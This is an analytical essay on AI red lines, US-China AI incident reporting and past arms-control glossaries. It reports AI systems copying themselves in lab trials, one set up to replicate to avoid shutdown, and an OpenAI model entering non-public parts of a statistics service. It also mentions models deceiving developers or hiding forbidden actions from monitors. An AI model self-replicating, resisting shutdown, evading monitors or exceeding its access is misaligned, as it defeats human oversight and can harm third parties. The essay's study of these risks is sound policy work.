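In July 2025 the scientists met in Shanghai to discuss misalignment, especially AI systems that deceive people. They emphasised that some systems already show the capability and propensity to undermine their makers' efforts to control them. In the Chinese press, Gu (2025) was less alarming about the present. The article, *AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, inferred from the evidence of deception that systems more intelligent than people might escape human control in the future. It also compared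 the earlier Beijing statement to the 紧箍咒, the spell that tightens a band around the Monkey King's head in the novel *Journey to the West*.

The Shanghai signatories called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Verifiability is a demanding requirement because somebody outside the laboratory must be able to check whether a line has been crossed. An inspector can count how many copies of a model are running on a company's computers, but has no way to measure whether a model has "unduly" increased its power.

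The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The scientists focused on people who use AI to attack others. They warned that within a year non-state actors with little technical skill would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states, and that biological misuse would soon follow. Tsinghua University's English account lists their priorities, such as protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on advanced models, but no new red lines. The Beijing red line on cyberattacks applies only to attacks that an AI system executes autonomously, so a criminal who directs a model step by step could do the same damage without crossing it.

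### Did two open models copy themselves over the line?

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have directly tested one of the five lines, the one on replication. In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) reported that two models anyone can download had crossed it. The team chose Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, because both can run entirely on a local machine. A copy of an agent that used OpenAI's o1 would still have depended on OpenAI's servers, so it would not have been separate from the original.

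The researchers connected each model to agent software that let it send commands to a Linux computer and read the results. The software also prompted the model to plan three steps ahead and write down what it still lacked. The model started in a folder that contained its own files. The researchers told it to make a running copy of itself on the same device, and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if the copy was separate from the original, worked like it and stayed running. To succeed, the model had to start two programs, the language model and its agent software, which sometimes took more than 30 steps.

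The team ran ten trials with each model and reset the computer after every one. Qwen succeeded in nine and Llama in five. Neither model refused in any trial. In three of the Llama trials the system never produced a workable plan, and at one point it started a dummy server in place of the language model. In another failed trial, a system ended the attempt by killing the server running its own model in response to a suspected port conflict. With only ten trials per model, the success rates are very rough. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 19% and 81%. But a single success may be enough to show that a model has crossed a red line that forbids an ability.

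The paper also describes a system that copied itself to avoid a shutdown, but the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate before it stopped. They name the signal as SIGKILL, which a Linux program cannot catch, so the code presumably reacted to something else. In a further test, they told a system to copy itself and pass the same order on to its copy, and both models succeeded.

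Whether any of this crossed the Beijing line depends on how one reads "without explicit human approval and assistance". The researchers approved the copying by ordering it, but gave no help once it had begun. If approval alone is enough, the systems did nothing forbidden. If both approval and assistance are required, the systems crossed the line, unless leaving the files in the folder and providing the hardware counts as assistance. Pan and colleagues' definition of self-replication requires that no human interferes but does not mention permission.

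| Case | Crossed, if only unapproved copying counts? | Crossed, if copying needs both approval and assistance? | Crossed, if the ability is enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fudan trials | No | Yes, unless the set-up counts as assistance | Yes |
| An agent starts helper copies under a general permission | No, if a general permission is "explicit" | Yes, unless the developer's software counts as assistance | Yes |
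| A model copies itself to outside computers unasked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model has the skill, but its developer has locked it in | No | No | Yes, if "able" refers to skill; no, if it refers to opportunity |

The Fudan team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), extended the test to 32 systems. Eleven replicated themselves, including some with models small enough to run on a personal computer. The paper explains that other testers had reported more reassuring results because they split replication into subtasks and found that models lacked the planning, creativity or persistence for some of them, while the Fudan researchers tested the whole process from start to finish.

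But "the whole process" meant only copying within a laboratory that did not try to prevent it. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s without any intelligence. People worry more about a model that leaves its developer's systems, pays for computers elsewhere and keeps running when people try to remove it. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench to measure the abilities this would require. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, stealing a model's files, installing them on new machines and keeping them running there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the five models tested. Given ten attempts, it had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only nine when the institute used the hardest versions. Models had trouble passing cloud companies'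 identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but were improving quickly.

The two results are compatible because the Fudan team tested whether a system could copy itself when nothing stood in its way, while the British institute tested whether it could do so when it faced obstacles. The British test is closer to the real danger for a model whose weights its developer keeps private. The Fudan test matters more for models like Llama and Qwen, because their weights are already public and nobody has to steal them. Both sets of results are now old, so they are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

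### Improvement when AI writes the code

The second half of the same red line, on improvement, seemed more remote in 2024 than replication did. It now concerns ordinary work at the leading laboratories, where AI models write much of the code for their successors. The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reported that in July 2026 more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned that they "could be close to automating AI research".

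The red line covers a new model "of similar or greater abilities" if an AI system creates it without explicit human approval and assistance. Few laboratories would admit to crossing it, because people still approve the budget and buy the chips. But approval could mean that an engineer reads every change the AI proposes, that a second AI reviews the changes and a manager approves only the final training run, or that a manager approves a month of computing time and lets the system choose its own experiments. One laboratory could count all three as human approval, and another only the first. Even then, an engineer who approves 200 changes in a morning has little time to check each one, much like an officer who approves 40 targets in ten minutes. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* notes that the criteria for "meaningful human approval remain unclear".

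The word "able" makes the line even stricter. If ability is what counts, a company crosses the line as soon as its system could do the work alone, even if a person still approves every step.

Companies have tried to define their own thresholds. In April 2025 OpenAI defined its highest level of risk from AI self-improvement partly by speed. A model would reach that level if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. Speed is much easier to measure than "explicit human approval", but it is a different criterion. A laboratory that moved five times as fast with a person approving every step would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not cross the Beijing line. A slow laboratory that let its AI work unsupervised would cross the Beijing line without reaching OpenAI's threshold.

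### Lines that somebody could measure

In July 2025, two organisations close to IDAIS published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, the most systematic Chinese attempt to make red lines measurable. They were Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-hosted that month's IDAIS meeting. The framework's red lines mark risks that nobody should tolerate, and its yellow lines give early warning, much like the thresholds proposed in Venice. Developers can deploy a model as usual in the green zone, but need stronger safeguards in the yellow zone and should suspend development or deployment in the red zone.

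The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas and found none in the red zone. For self-replication, most were green and a few reasoning models were yellow. Seven months earlier, the Fudan team had announced that two older and weaker models had already crossed the red line. Xudong Pan of the Fudan team, the head of Concordia AI and a scientist from the Shanghai AI Laboratory all signed the IDAIS statement that month, with its call for verifiable red lines. Although they shared a country and a language and had signed the same text, their organisations had published opposite answers on whether any model had crossed the red line for self-replication, because each had drawn the line in a different place.

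Some disputes would remain even if the red lines were numerical. If a red line were a 50% success rate in a copying test, Llama would be exactly on it, and a small improvement in the agent software could push the same model over it. Testers would have to agree on the software, the number of attempts and the obstacles, as well as the percentage. It would still be better for the two sides to argue about a test they could both run.

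In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting of CISS proposed that researchers in China, the United States and elsewhere work out which capabilities to test and what evidence to require before deployment. They would also have to find ways to make independent checks without exposing trade secrets.

### The uses of a vague agreement

People who defend the IDAIS red lines usually value the agreement as a start and don't claim that two laboratories could apply the lines immediately. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, argued at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 that the stakes and the uncertainty were so high that countries urgently needed to agree on which risks were intolerable. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who took part in Beijing, found "remarkable agreement" there, Silicon UK reported. Chinese officials who heard the proposal the next day, at a meeting attended by a former vice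 foreign minister, "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, though enthusiasm is not a commitment. The history of the Pugwash conferences supports this defence. Scientists at the first meetings in the late 1950s got people from both sides used to discussing a test ban treaty, although they did not write the one signed in 1963.

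The red lines have shown that Chinese and Western scientists share many of the same worries, which was not obvious in 2023. They have been less useful for reaching decisions. Futurism complained that the Venice statement was relatively vague about the risks and how they might arise. Later meetings mostly added procedures around the five lines (thresholds, audits, verification) and left words like "unduly" undefined.

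Governments could do this. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable lines by the end of 2026. It left them the difficult choice of which lines to draw. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that came up in expert discussions. Loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction are close to the Beijing list. The others include human rights, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of children, on which Washington and Beijing have far less in common. The experts did not fully agree on the specific lines either. A year after the Global Call, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three organisations were still asking governments to act swiftly. The demand in the title was a limit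 on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Dong accepts that verification cannot keep politics out of decisions about where to draw the red lines, and this demand shows why. The companies closest to automating AI research are mostly American, so a strict line on improvement would slow them down first. A Chinese official might therefore support it for reasons unrelated to safety, and an American official might suspect this even if the Chinese official's concern was sincere.

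## What counts as an AI incident, and what to call the technology

The agreement the two governments announced in September 2026 contains no red lines and defines no terms. The Chinese version is three sentences long and is the seventh of eight items in a list that Xinhua published on 26 September. Under it, the two sides would establish a "China-US AI Dialogue" (中美人工智能对话) on the technology's risks and benefits, hold the next dialogue in November, and set up a channel for communicating about "AI incidents" (人工智能事件). The American version, in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), is just as brief. Neither version specifies which events the channel is for, who would staff it or what should happen after a warning.

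### Two names for one technology

According to the White House, Trump and Xi also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026; Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But the Chinese list uses 人工智能, the ordinary word for AI. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, also used it when answering a question about the dialogue two days later, according to Xinhua. The two official texts differ only on this term, which the leaders had supposedly settled. Perhaps Xi didn't object to the American name and the White House counted that as agreement.

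The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI of every kind. Trump adopted it after complaining on social media about the term AI, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* recounts. But "superintelligence" already meant AI that far surpasses people, as does the usual Chinese word for it, 超级智能.

That word does not appear in the Chinese list, so a translator in Beijing who received an American message about an "SI incident" would have to choose between two translations. The literal one, 超级智能事件, could make a Chinese official think that an American laboratory had built a superhuman machine and that something had gone wrong with it. The official one, 人工智能事件, is what the Americans mean, but a translator under pressure might be reluctant to replace a dramatic word with a mild one. A Chinese warning about an "AI incident" would not cause this problem in Washington.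 One sentence stating that SI and 人工智能 mean the same thing would remove the risk.

The name could also affect which systems the channel covers, though probably less than its wording suggests. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) says the White House's term applies to "emerging technologies", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken of serious incidents involving a country's "SI models". Ten-year-old image recognition software that guides a patrol drone is AI, but few people would call it an emerging technology or an SI model. An official could use the name as an excuse not to report the software's mistake.

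It is even less clear which channel would cover incidents involving weapons. The Chinese list ends with a separate note that the two armed forces will soon sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a boundary, officials could not tell from either text whether to use the AI channel or the military one. One side might send its explanation through the AI channel while the other waited for it on the military channel.

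### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that each side would use the channel to alert the other to serious incidents. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary of the dialogue did not list these subjects.

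A week later, EconoTimes found no public statement on staffing, what made an incident reportable or what either government should do after an alert. Wang Zhiyuan's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, had already noted that Bessent was leading for the United States but that no Chinese official had clearly taken charge of the channel. Wang thought the main unsettled question was who would decide what counted as a "serious national security threat", and whether one side could set the threshold alone. According to Wang, China insists on reciprocity because it does not want the Americans to control the definition.

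Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control, but does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the account from China's foreign ministry has Trump calling for cooperation on "super intelligence" but describes no specific safety mechanism. Chinese officials therefore seem willing to use the American term when they report Trump's words.

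BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the leaders had agreed it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The article links this remark to the word "minimum", although its summary suggests that the leaders had not defined superintelligence. On either reading, they agreed on a phrase without settling what it meant. The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI.

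It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. Wang had expected it in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said that the meeting there would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account nor the two news reports mention a session between officials. The leaders did talk about AI, which arguably counts as the "next exchange" promised in both English versions. But the Chinese version promises a next "dialogue" (对话), the same word used in the new body's name, so a Chinese reader would expect a proper session. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects the leaders to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which is their next chance to announce progress.

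### A cargo ship and a chatbot

An event from the spring of 2026 shows why the definition of "incident" matters. Wang retells it from a CNN report of 18 September. During the conflict with Iran, an intelligence analyst in the American special operations command used an AI chatbot to analyse a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and realised it was baseless. CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon would not comment, and a Chinese spokesperson said they knew nothing about it.

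Wang suggests that this near miss led to the incident channel, citing an eight-hour meeting between Bessent and Chinese officials in New York two days after CNN published the story. Neither government has linked the channel to the near miss. The timing is weak evidence, since governments rarely arrange talks of that length in two days, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start a dialogue on AI.

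Whether the cargo ship case was an AI incident depends on the wording used. The chatbot did only what the analyst asked, but did it badly, and people could have stopped the operation at every stage. The case was therefore not a loss of control under the American glossary entry, though it arguably was under the Chinese one, because nobody intended the chatbot to invent a cargo. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short report in English, says the channel is for "AI-related incidents". The case fits that phrase easily, but it fits the State Council's wording, "AI incidents", less well, because a person made the dangerous decision. Experts' proposals in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* include a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, and that wording would exclude the case.

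If the troops had boarded, Beijing would have badly needed to know that they did so because of faulty intelligence from a chatbot, not because of a decision to confront China. But while the operation remained secret, reporting the near miss would have revealed that the United States was watching the ship and had nearly seized it. A rule requiring countries to report such near misses would be valuable, but it is hard to imagine either government obeying it.

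### Where to set the threshold

Without some threshold the channel would be useless, because small incidents are so common that officials would soon stop reading the warnings carefully. Wang cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55% more than the year before. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation, recorded 306 cases in July 2026 alone, about ten a day, of what Wang calls 失控, or loss of control.

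Proposals for a channel differ on its purpose, and so on the threshold for reporting an incident. In Lawfare in 2024, Christian Ruhl suggested either a hotline for both civilian and military AI or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines. Ruhl wanted the channel to prevent unintended escalation and to protect against accidents and unexpected effects of advanced civilian models. To prevent escalation, it is worth reporting a harmless event that looks hostile. Protecting against accidents also makes it worth reporting events that could do great damage, even if nobody would mistake them for an attack.

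Existing laws offer more precise thresholds, but lawmakers wrote them for domestic regulators. California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
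- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

China has no exact equivalent for AI. The closest rules are the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents (国家网络安全事件报告管理办法), in force since November 2025. They cover harm to networks, information systems or data caused by attacks, human mistakes or software faults. Operators must report incidents graded "relatively major" (较大) or higher, such as those that cause direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) or leak the personal data of more than a million people. SB 53's only financial threshold for incidents comes from its definition of catastrophic risk, and at $1 billion it is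 more than a thousand times higher.

The deadlines differ just as much. Operators of critical infrastructure in China have an hour to report, and most others have four. A developer in California normally has 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A Chinese regulator might therefore learn of an incident two weeks before American officials would.

The table compares these two thresholds with a third question, which matters more between rival governments. The first event in the table is based on a real one. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a service that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

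| Event | Critical safety incident under SB 53? | Reportable under the Chinese rules, if the affected system were in China? | Could the other government mistake it for a hostile act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American model enters closed parts of a foreign government's statistics service and takes no personal records | Probably not: nobody is hurt | Probably not, unless the data matter to national security | Yes |
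| A model under development hides a forbidden action from its developer's monitors | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No, if it damages no network or data | No |
| A faulty AI system costs a domestic bank $10 million | No | Yes | Unlikely |
| A chatbot's false report sends troops to board a foreign ship | No, if nobody is hurt | No | Yes |

The two laws treat the second and third events differently, but neither clearly covers the first or the fourth, the two most likely to cause a crisis. If the statistics service had been Chinese, its administrators would have seen an intrusion that appeared to come from an American company's computers, and they would have had no quick way to tell whether it was a training exercise or espionage.

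Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument about the channel in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on nuclear and technological dangers. As EconoTimes summarises it, LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But LaRoche argues that Washington and Beijing have not yet agreed which incidents to report or what the right response would be, so one side might mistake a technical event for an attack.

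The existing laws support the first part of this argument, since copying either country's threshold would leave out the events that LaRoche worries about. A better criterion for warning the other country would be whether it might detect the event and mistake it for an attack. Officials could apply this criterion without deciding whether anyone had lost control or how intelligent the system was. But it could miss a model that copied itself across the internet, which might not look like an attack and still be dangerous to both countries. A second criterion could therefore cover events that might spread to the other country and that its government could do something about.

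Criteria would also make silence informative. If China hears nothing from the United States after an intrusion, it can conclude almost nothing, because the United States has never promised to report such events. If both governments had agreed on criteria, silence would mean that the event did not meet them, that the other government did not know about it, or that it was breaking its promise to report. Silence would still be ambiguous, but China would have grounds to ask about the event.

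One argument against strict criteria is that officials dislike admitting mistakes, and a precise list would let them stay silent about anything not on it. A vague word such as "serious" at least allows a warning about something nobody foresaw. The two governments could keep the vague word so that either may send a warning, and add a short list of events they must report. This would also partly address the Chinese worry about one-sided definitions, because the two governments would agree on the list together, even if each remained free to report more.

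### What a government knows, and what it would write

Criteria are of little use if the government applying them doesn't know what has happened. Sara Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, considers this the main weakness of a popular model for the channel, the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Those centres exchange notifications that arms control agreements require. Each government reports its own actions, so it has the information, and the agreements specify when it must send a notification.

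Neither condition holds for AI. Private companies build the most advanced models, and Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that the US regulates them lightly and that some recent break-ins became known only because companies reported them, sometimes months later. Al-Sayed concludes that such a channel would be pointless unless the companies are regulated. This slightly overstates the case, because a government that learned of an incident by chance could still use the channel to explain it. But the channel could not provide reliable early warning unless companies had to report incidents to their governments quickly.

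Al-Sayed sees value in the nuclear centres' short, fixed message formats, since drafting one for AI would force both governments to think through technical and organisational questions. Existing laws could supply much of the content. A report under SB 53 must include the date, a short plain description, why the event qualifies and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The Chinese rules require more, including the affected system, the harm so far, the measures taken, the likely course of events, the suspected cause and any help the operator needs. They also let an operator who cannot yet establish the cause send the basic facts first and the rest later. A bilateral channel would need the same rule, because a government that waited for a full explanation could easily send its warning too late to be useful.

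Neither form was written for a rival government, so both leave out what such a reader would most want to know: whether the sending government ordered the action, whether the system is still running, and what the sender wants the recipient to do or not do. In a message about the statistics service, American officials might state that a company's model had entered it during an exercise, that no official had ordered this, that the company had stopped the model at a given time, and that the administrators should change their passwords. They would not need the terms "loss of control" or "super intelligence". A suspicious recipient might not believe that no official had ordered the intrusion, but could check whether it had stopped at the stated time.

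Governments might hesitate to give even this much detail. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. He also warned that distrust between the governments could hold back progress.

### No glossary entry in an official text

No official text can be shown to have adopted an entry from the Brookings–CISS glossaries. The September agreement defines no terms, and "AI incident", the term the channel depends on, is not among the ten risk terms that the American side has defined since 2025. SB 53 uses "loss of control" as a threshold but does not define it, and California adopted the law in September 2025, four months before the two glossary entries on the term came out.

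Officials still describe the human role in the two different ways that the glossaries recorded in 2024. Bessent wants to keep "human judgment" in command, and Xi wants AI to remain under "human control". These phrases resemble the glossaries' headings, but that is not evidence that the experts influenced officials, because the experts took the terms from their governments. The Pentagon was using "human judgment" long before the experts compiled their lists, and the Chinese authors based their entry on controllability partly on Foreign Ministry papers.

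The Chinese term 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", also remains a source of ambiguity. Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting had Xi warning of AI's "safety risks", while EconoTimes, citing the Chinese foreign ministry, rendered the same remark as "security risks".

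## Earlier glossaries between rival states

Experts from rival countries had tried to agree on shared terms at least three times before the Brookings–CISS teams did. American and Chinese scientists published a glossary of nuclear terms in 2008, American and Russian experts agreed on two short lists of cyber terms in 2011 and 2014, and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states published their own nuclear glossary in 2015. All three groups set out to write definitions that every side accepted. The AI teams planned to do the same before they settled for parallel lists. The earlier projects therefore offer some evidence of how useful agreed definitions are.

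### A thousand nuclear terms in two languages

The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) came out of unofficial talks much like the Brookings–CISS ones. A committee of the US academy and a group of Chinese arms control scientists had been meeting for almost 20 years. Even with interpreters and bilingual participants, they often found that the two sides interpreted the same term differently, according to the preface. They started work on the glossary in 2006 and agreed on the final list in November 2007. Richard Garwin and Hu Side, who guided the work, had both designed nuclear weapons for their countries. The US Energy Department paid for the American side.

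The US–China nuclear glossary has about 1,000 terms, which the teams sorted into three classes. They paired most terms with an equivalent in the other language. If a term had one meaning in one language but several possible meanings in the other, they wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. If a term had several meanings within one language, they listed each meaning. "Nuclear weapon" needed four definitions, including one from NATO and one from the Russian government, according to Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009). The teams originally planned to define only about 100 terms, so most of the book is a translation dictionary. "Crisis stability", for example, has a Chinese equivalent but no definition.

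One of the hardest terms was "assassin's mace" (杀手锏, shāshǒujiǎn). American strategists use it for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow, particularly if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan. The Chinese team dismissed it as American jargon and agreed to include it only after learning that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The glossary defines it as a metal weapon thrown at an enemy unexpectedly and, metaphorically, as a special skill used at a critical moment. Both senses are correct, but the definition leaves out the strategy that interested Americans.

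Even an agreed definition can differ between its two languages. In English, the entry for "dissuasion" quotes an American aim of persuading other powers "to refrain from initiating a competition in military capabilities". In Chinese, the aim is to persuade other major powers to give up competing with the United States (放弃与美国在军事能力方面的竞争). An English reader might think that Washington wants to avoid an arms race, and a Chinese reader that it wants to stay ahead for good. (The Chinese entry on crisis management also contains 失控, the word for loss of control, where the English has "get out of hand".)

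The National Academies credit the glossary with leading to the one that the five nuclear powers produced, which is its best documented result. Raymond Jeanloz, a member of the American team, told Physics Today that the process had been "enormously useful" because the discussions gave the Americans a better understanding of what the translations implied. That benefit went to the participants, who may not be the people on duty years later.

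### The trouble with 威慑

The usual Chinese translation of "deterrence" is 威慑 (wēishè), and the 2008 glossary defines both words as "the prevention from action by fear of the consequences". It has a separate entry for "compellence" (威逼, wēibī), the use of threats to make an opponent do something. Each language therefore has a separate word for each idea, so the teams had solved the problem, at least in the written definitions.

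The earlier glossaries had not changed how people in China used 威慑, the word usually translated as "deterrence". Li Bin (2015), a professor at Tsinghua, wrote in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* that 威慑 actually means "coercion", which for Americans includes both deterrence and compellence. He insisted that this was not a translation error. American strategists generally believe they can distinguish the two by asking whether a threat is meant to change the status quo (compellence) or not (deterrence). Chinese strategists doubt that this works in small conflicts or when a small conflict grows. For example, a country might attack with conventional forces and rely on its nuclear weapons to discourage a counterattack. Discouraging the counterattack is deterrence when considered alone, but compellence when considered as part of the whole sequence.

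The glossary's agreed entry on compellence left the line between compellence and deterrence unsettled, even for readers who accepted the entry. A note in the entry adds another test, under which compellence tries to stop an action already underway and deterrence tries to prevent a future one. Suppose country A seizes an island from country B and threatens a nuclear strike if B tries to retake it. This threat is deterrence under the note, because B has not yet acted, but compellence under the status quo test, because A is forcing B to accept a change. If B instead threatens a nuclear strike unless A's advancing troops stop, the threat is compellence under the note but deterrence under the status quo test.

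The difference affects how each side understands the other. When Americans describe their nuclear forces as a deterrent, they mean something defensive, but a Chinese listener may hear a threat. When a Chinese official calls for stronger 威慑, an American who reads "deterrence" in the translation may not realize that China might also want the ability to force others to act. *Understanding Weishe* (2025) discusses Xi Jinping's call for a strong "strategic weishe force system" and suggests that "coercion" may be the better translation. *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* traces the Chinese word to the idea of winning without fighting and also prefers "coercion", but notes that "deterrence" is the customary translation.

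Four years after the glossary came out, Sethi (2012) reported in *Can China and The U.S. Speak 'Nuclear'?* that people were still comparing the two countries' nuclear dialogue to "chickens talking with ducks". Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University made much the same complaint in The Star's *As US rivalry intensifies, Chinese strategists call for new approach* (2024). According to Jiang, China's military research institutes use 威慑 (deterrence) to mean both stopping a rival from acting and forcing it to act. The 2008 glossary's entry gives only the first meaning. A parallel glossary would probably have included both, because the Chinese team could have defined 威慑 as its own armed forces do.

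### The five nuclear powers leave out the hard words

Governments wrote the second glossary. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China agreed to write it in 2009, at the first conference of the P5 Process. Two years later, in Paris, they set up a working group led by China. In their statement from Paris, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), they said they wanted to make their nuclear consultations more efficient. One official said the idea came from treaty negotiations between the United States and Russia, which differs from the National Academies' account of the project's origin. Both origins may have played a part.

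The five states proposed more than 2,000 terms and had cut them to between 200 and 300 by early 2013, according to *The Art of the Possible* (Berger and Chalmers, 2014). They then had to agree on a definition of each term in English before translating it into the other languages, and fell behind schedule because of disputes that they did not make public. Berger and Chalmers still expected the states to finish on time, "perhaps minus any divisive terms". They proposed judging the glossary by whether it contained agreed definitions that did not already exist elsewhere, and whether it covered terms that future disarmament talks would need, such as "nuclear warhead".

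China submitted the glossary on behalf of all five states in May 2015, at a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some countries without nuclear weapons complained that the five had borrowed many definitions from existing glossaries, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's, and had left out vocabulary about disarmament. One critic quoted in the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020) said that the exercise added "insult to injury" when the five were backing away from earlier promises to disarm.

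The Diplomat's *US-China Strategic Nuclear Terminology* (2016) lists other gaps that Li Bin found. The glossary was precise about technical matters such as testing and monitoring, but lacked several general terms that Americans and Chinese understand differently, including "deterrence", "compellence", "arms race" and "threat".

Defining "nuclear warhead" would not prevent a misunderstanding over "arms race". China has long promised not to take part in an arms race. As Li Bin explains, Chinese speakers use the phrase for a contest over global dominance, so the promise rules out building a huge arsenal for that purpose. But it does not rule out building more missiles so that some could still get through American missile defences. Americans usually call that an arms race too, and might conclude that China had broken its promise.

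Officials from the five states rejected the criticism. One told the European Leadership Network that the glossary was about "narrowing the gap between different interpretations of the same term", and that borrowing definitions was worthwhile because it let the five governments reaffirm earlier work. A definition that five rival governments have accepted does have more authority than the same words in an agency's handbook, but Li Bin's concern was with the missing terms. Li still defended the project as a necessary step, as did Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control.

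Officials also argued that continuing to talk when relations were so bad was an achievement. They said this about the P5 Process as a whole, and the record only partly supports the idea that the glossary kept it going. The five held no formal conferences in 2017 or 2018, even though they had left plenty of terms for a second edition. When China revived the process, the glossary gave the experts work to do. They met three times in Beijing in 2019 and once in London in February 2020, where the five announced that a second edition was ready. This was just over ten years after the original decision, which may explain Xiao Qian's figure of ten years. The United Nations' *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2021) records that China again submitted the glossary on behalf of all five.

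### Cyber terms for Washington and Moscow

Several organisations had sponsored attempts at a US–Russian cyber glossary for more than a decade, but all had stalled over the word "cybersecurity". Americans treated it as a separate subject, mainly about protecting computers and networks. Russians saw it as an inseparable part of "information security", which in Russian usage also covers the content of information. A foreign website that encourages Russians to protest can therefore threaten information security even if every computer is working properly.

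Experts from the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and the Information Security Institute of Moscow State University avoided the problem by agreeing to treat "cyber" as a subset of "information", according to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*. They could then define 20 terms, most of them beginning with "cyber", in both English and Russian, and published them in April 2011. They defined cyberspace, for example, as "an electronic medium" for information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). Both sides could accept this definition because it leaves open whether a message can itself be a threat. The experts did not settle the argument about everything else that "information" included.

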